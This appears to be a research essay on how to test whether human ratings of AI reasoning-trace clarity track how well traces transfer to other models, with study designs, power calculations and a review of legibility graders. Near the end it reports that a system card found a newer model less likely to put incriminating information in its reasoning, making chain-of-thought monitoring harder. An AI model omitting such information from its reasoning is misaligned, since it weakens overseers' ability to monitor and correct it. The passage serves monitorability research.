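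Even benchmarks written by experts can contain many errors. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an audit of 202 text-only physics questions from one such benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam. The automatic grader had rejected a model's answers to 98 of them. The audit attributed 86 of these rejections to errors in the benchmark, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. Excluding the faulty questions raised the average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 47% to 79%. Specialists in condensed matter physics also reviewed all 50 questions in another benchmark and found errors in 30.

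If an answer almost never matches a faulty reference by luck, then

measured accuracy = true accuracy × share of questions without errors

For the 202 physics questions, this gives 0.79 × 116/202, or 45%, which is close to the 47% the model originally scored. The true figure may be slightly below 79%, since the audit seems to have looked for errors only among answers the grader had rejected. Still, a researcher who relied on the original references would have concluded that the model's reasoning was wrong more than half the time. This would have badly distorted any relationship between clarity ratings and correctness.

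Even questions that specialists write can be ambiguous. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems from specialists across theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day without AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the right final answer to 49 of them. After the final runs, an automated check showed that two problems didn't fully specify their conventions, so the grading key had to allow more than one answer for those two. The researchers warn that other ambiguities may remain undetected.

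Chandra and colleagues simplified the grading by converting answers to numbers wherever they could, and they graded only the final answers, not the reasoning. Asking people to rate that reasoning for clarity would be much harder. The researchers doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems, and they expect specialists in one area not to know even the terminology of another. Most professional physicists reading a trace from outside their field would be in much the same position as the high-school graduates who read R1's solutions to exam problems.

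## How could the link be tested better?

No published study has collected clarity ratings and transfer scores for enough separate reasoning traces to show whether the two are correlated. The study proposed below would do this, mostly by combining methods that researchers have already used separately.

### Comparing traces one by one

Pal and colleagues had four sources of traces and ten problems. A larger study could have 12 models each write a trace for the same 12 problems, making 144 traces. Each participant would rate 12 of them, one for each problem and one from each model, so nobody would see a problem twice. Twelve participants could rate every trace once, and 60 could give each trace five ratings. Running the survey once with people who know the subject and once with people who don't would show whether ratings predict transfer better when the rater can check the reasoning.

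The researchers would also give every trace to a set of receiving models and record how often the models agreed and how often they were right. Five receivers are too few, because they can produce only seven different consistency scores for a single trace. Model answers are cheap, so the study could use ten or more receivers from several families. None of the receivers should have written any of the traces, since models agree more when one of them wrote the trace.

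An easier first step would be to collect human ratings of the traces that Roytburg and colleagues have already released with their code. Their method gives each trace a transfer score. The main drawback is the length of the traces, which averaged 5,716 tokens for OpenReasoning-Nemotron. A person would need more than 15 minutes to read one that long, so researchers would have to choose problems with shorter traces or spread the survey over several sessions.

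### A model of the ratings

A mixed-effects model is a regression that estimates a few general effects while allowing for differences between particular people, problems and sources. In words, a simple one for this study would be

rating = overall average + transfer + length + leakage + rater + problem + source + trace + noise

and in symbols

yᵣₜ = β₀ + β₁Tₜ + β₂Lₜ + β₃Aₜ + uᵣ + vₚ + wₛ + zₜ + εᵣₜ

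Here yᵣₜ is the rating that person r gives trace t, which answers problem p and comes from source s. Tₜ is the trace's transfer score, Lₜ is its length, and Aₜ measures how much of the answer a receiver could copy from the trace. The next four terms allow for a harsh or generous rater (uᵣ), an easy or hard problem (vₚ), a source whose style people like (wₛ), and anything else about the trace that all its raters notice (zₜ). εᵣₜ is the noise in a single rating.

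The main result would be β₁, the number of points by which ratings rise with each unit of transfer when length and leakage are held constant. The researchers could also split Tₜ into the source model's average transfer and the trace's difference from that average. This would let them test separately whether people prefer models whose traces transfer well and whether clearer traces from the same model transfer better.

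Because length may partly reflect completeness, it would be best to report β₁ both with and without the length term.

### How many traces the study needs

The usual approximation for the number of independent traces needed to detect a correlation r is

n = (2.8 ÷ z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the conventional significance threshold, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that really exists. The study needs about 85 traces to detect a correlation of 0.3, where z is 0.31, and about 29 to detect one of 0.5. At best, Pal and colleagues' 40 traces, analysed one by one, could have reliably detected a correlation of about 0.43 or more.

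More ratings of the same trace reduce the noise in a single point on the graph but don't add to n. How much this helps depends on how well raters agree. In the earlier study of explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, raters' agreement on plausibility was 0.39. The table assumes the same agreement for clarity, a true correlation of 0.3, and perfectly measured transfer.

| Raters per trace | Correlation the study would observe | Traces needed | Ratings needed |
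|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 222 | 222 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 113 | 565 |
| 20 | 0.29 | 92 | 1,840 |

Money is better spent on more traces than on more raters per trace. Using one rater per trace is cheapest but wouldn't show how much raters agree, so five is a reasonable compromise.

The traces also have to be independent, but traces that share a model or a problem are not. With 12 sources and 12 problems, subtracting the average for each source and each problem from the 144 traces leaves 11 × 11 = 121 independent comparisons, slightly more than the 113 needed with five raters. A correlation between the source averages would still rest on only 12 points, so it would have to exceed 0.58 to be significant.

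### Asking people to use the trace

People could take the same test as the receiving models. They would get the question, a calculator and the trace with its answer removed, and give their own answer. A lack of medical expertise needn't rule this out, since some of the receiving models couldn't solve many of the problems alone either.

Human transfer would then be

share of people who give the trace's answer after reading it − share who give it without reading it

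The test also works with traces that reach a wrong answer. If the kidney trace leaves out the adjustment for women, it implies 40 instead of 34. Suppose 60% of readers answer 40, compared with 5% of people who see only the question. Human transfer is then 55 percentage points, even though the trace misled most of its readers. Wrong traces are especially useful because few people would reach the same wrong answer on their own.

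If the researchers removed only the stated answer, a reader could still succeed by doing the last multiplication. The researchers could also cut the traces off partway through, as Sivakumaran and colleagues did for their listener models. Each person would see only one version of each problem.

Different people should solve the problems and rate the traces, because someone who has just reached an answer easily will probably rate the trace as clear. Solving needs more people than rating, because yes-or-no results are noisy. Even with 20 readers per trace, the standard error is up to 11 percentage points. Having that many readers would take 240 people working through 12 problems each, plus a smaller group who see only the questions.

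This measure would help explain a weak correlation between ratings and model transfer. If the traces that helped people also helped models but the ratings predicted neither, the ratings would be a poor measure of how helpful a trace is. If the ratings predicted human transfer but not model transfer, people would be good judges of what helps people, but different traces would help models.

### Changing the style or the content

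Even a strong correlation across 144 traces wouldn't show what causes it. To find the cause, the researchers could edit 40 traces, making four versions of each by combining two styles with two levels of content.

One edit changes the style but keeps every step and number, such as turning the full kidney trace into terse notes or a rambling trace into tidy prose. The other edit removes a step that the reader needs, such as the multiplication by 0.85, and rewords the surrounding text to hide the gap. A model could do the rewriting, but people would have to check that the restyled versions kept the same content. Specialists would choose which step to delete before anyone tests the receivers, because choosing steps already shown to matter to models would guarantee the result. As a control, the researchers could also delete a sentence of similar length that only repeats earlier content.

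Emmons and colleagues have already automated similar edits to test a model that grades traces. They damaged legibility by replacing words with nonsense, switching languages every few words, or imitating the odd style that earlier researchers had found in some models' reasoning. They damaged coverage by having a model find and delete an important step. Nobody seems to have shown traces with each kind of edit to both human raters and receiving models.

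The next table lists the results to expect under four explanations. Transfer here means that the receivers reach the original trace's answer, not just that they agree with each other, because after a deletion they could all agree on 40.

| Explanation | Clearer style, same content | Needed step deleted | Correlation across unedited traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear presentation helps both people and models | Ratings and transfer rise | Ratings and transfer fall | Positive, even among equally complete traces |
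| Both need complete reasoning, but only people care about style | Only ratings rise | Ratings and transfer fall | Positive, but gone among equally complete traces |
| Ratings depend only on the surface | Only ratings rise | Only transfer falls | Near zero |
| Receivers mostly copy the answer | Only ratings rise | Transfer holds unless the step contained the answer | Gone after controlling for leakage |

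Each of these explanations could be partly right, and the sizes of the changes would show how much each contributes. With 40 originals, the study could detect an average change of a little under half a standard deviation. The receiving models should include some weak ones, since a strong one may have already learned the formula and fill in the missing step.

### Could a model replace the raters?

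Human ratings are by far the most expensive part of this design, so researchers may want to have a model grade clarity instead. The best-documented method is a pair of rubrics from Emmons and colleagues, who published them with the full prompt so that any capable model can apply them.

| Score | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unintelligible, or in a different language from the question | None of the necessary steps |
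| 1 | Mostly unintelligible | Just a few of them |
| 2 | Understandable in parts | Some, with several important ones missing |
| 3 | Mostly understandable, with occasional difficult phrases | Most |
| 4 | Completely understandable and easy to follow | All |

The examples in the prompt show that legibility scores can be a poor guide to transfer. They use the question of how long a right triangle's hypotenuse is if the other sides are 3 and 4. A trace that includes only the step of computing √25 = 5 gets 4 for legibility and 2 for coverage. A complete explanation in German gets 4 for coverage but 0 for legibility because the question was in English, even though most receiving models would have no trouble with the German.

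The legibility scores also varied too little to be useful for a correlation. Emmons and colleagues graded five models' correct answers to very hard questions, and the average legibility scores ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% of the maximum. No trace scored below 2. DeepSeek-R1 got 99.2%, but readers in Bhambri and colleagues' study gave its raw traces only 3.46 out of 5 for being easy to follow. The two studies used different questions, and they also applied different standards. Emmons and colleagues' rubric gives top marks to anything a person could follow, while human readers also mark a trace down for being tiring.

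GPT-OSS-120B scored 99.7% on the rubric, half a percentage point above R1, yet Roytburg and colleagues ranked it 11th of 12 for transfer utility and R1 third. So small a difference in scores means little, but these results give no sign that the rubric can identify traces that help weaker models.

### Checking the grader against people

Emmons and colleagues first tested their grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on altered versions of a chemistry solution trace that a person had judged perfect. They made its language increasingly flowery until it was only random characters, or removed more and more of the derivation. They decided what score each version deserved and revised the grader's prompt until its scores matched. They then damaged real traces automatically, and legibility scores fell to between 0 and 50%.

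These tests show that the grader can recognize gibberish and large gaps, but not that it can rank ordinary traces as people would, because the researchers report no comparison with ratings from independent readers.

Emmons and colleagues also repeated the grading with a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It ranked the five models in the same order, but Qwen3-235B's legibility score fell from 97.3% to 93.6%. This drop is larger than the original gap between the best and worst models, so scores from different graders aren't directly comparable. Both graders ranked the two Gemini models first and second. No grader came from outside the Gemini family, so it is impossible to tell whether the graders favoured their own family or the Gemini models wrote more clearly.

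To calibrate the grader properly, researchers would first have people rate a few hundred traces that range from poor to excellent. They would adjust the grader on some of these traces and test it on the rest, comparing traces of the same problem so that the grader couldn't do well by recognizing easy questions. They could then check whether the grader agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. The edited traces would provide a second check, because a useful stand-in for human raters should react to a change of style or a missing step as people do, including when people fail to notice the change.

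Another problem with coverage scores, which Emmons and colleagues point out, is that the grader's ability implicitly determines which steps a trace can skip and still get full marks. A stronger grader may therefore overlook gaps that a weak receiver or a person new to the subject could not fill.

### What AI developers report

Developers may soon publish more of these scores. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) propose that developers disclose five indicators of how well others can monitor their models' reasoning. One indicator, naturalness, is the average score on a 0-to-4 legibility rubric for problems the model solved. A grader model, calibrated against human ratings, would assign the scores. The rubric closely matches Emmons and colleagues', though the footnotes credit a different paper that Emmons co-wrote. An earlier version of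 the proposal, from July 2026, would have measured the share of tokens in human language instead.

Davies and Bearman reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. They marked all three as "partial" on naturalness. All three publish some evidence of legibility, but they define it differently, and only Google DeepMind reports it in line with the proposed measure. Outsiders can't check the scores without access to the raw traces.

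The proposal arguably favours the less useful measure for testing the link with transfer. When Davies and Bearman scored their candidate measures, naturalness tied with a measure of coverage and verbosity, and they chose naturalness because it measures readability more directly. But whether a trace contains the necessary steps probably matters more for transfer.

Reasoning can also stay legible while becoming harder to monitor. Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind as saying that monitoring Gemini 4 Argon is "more challenging compared to past models", although its reasoning remains legible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that monitorability fell compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. A reader can find such a trace clear even though it omits that information.

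On its alignment blog, OpenAI calls it a failure of faithfulness when information is missing from a trace, and a failure of legibility when the information is present but the monitor can't understand it. Under this definition, legibility depends on who or what is reading. Roytburg and colleagues observe that researchers define the word inconsistently, with some using human readers, some a model judge and others a weak model that looks for mistakes. Researchers who publish a legibility score therefore need to specify the reader.

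The near-perfect scores from 2025 may not last. Davies and Bearman note that when OpenAI published examples of its agents' reasoning in October 2026, it added plain-language interpretations, presumably because readers would have struggled with the originals. The rubric will become more useful for research if newer models' traces vary more in legibility.

### When models measure both sides

Using a model to grade clarity creates a further problem in a study of transfer, because models would then measure both clarity and transfer. Models may share biases that people don't have, such as favoring text that resembles their own. The evidence for REMUL's legibility gains has this weakness, since a model judged the reasoning traces and other models had helped train the model that wrote them.

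Calibration against people doesn't solve this. Suppose that

model's clarity score = H + M

transfer score = M + E

where H is what people find clear, M is what models find easy for reasons that don't matter to people, and E is everything else that affects transfer. If the three are unrelated and vary equally, the model's clarity scores correlate with human clarity at 0.71, which would look like good calibration. They also correlate with transfer at 0.5. Yet human clarity and transfer aren't correlated at all. Even a grader that correlated at 0.9 with people could show a correlation of up to 0.44 with transfer when the true link was zero.

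Using different model families for writing, grading and receiving would reduce the overlap but not remove it, because most models learn from similar text. It would be safer to have a model screen thousands of traces and pick a sample that covers the full range of clarity, then have people rate that sample for the main test. Researchers could also add the model's clarity scores to the analysis of transfer alongside the human ratings. If the scores still predicted transfer among traces that people rated equally, they might reflect something that affects only models, or clarity that the few raters had missed. Collecting more human ratings for those traces would help distinguish these explanations.
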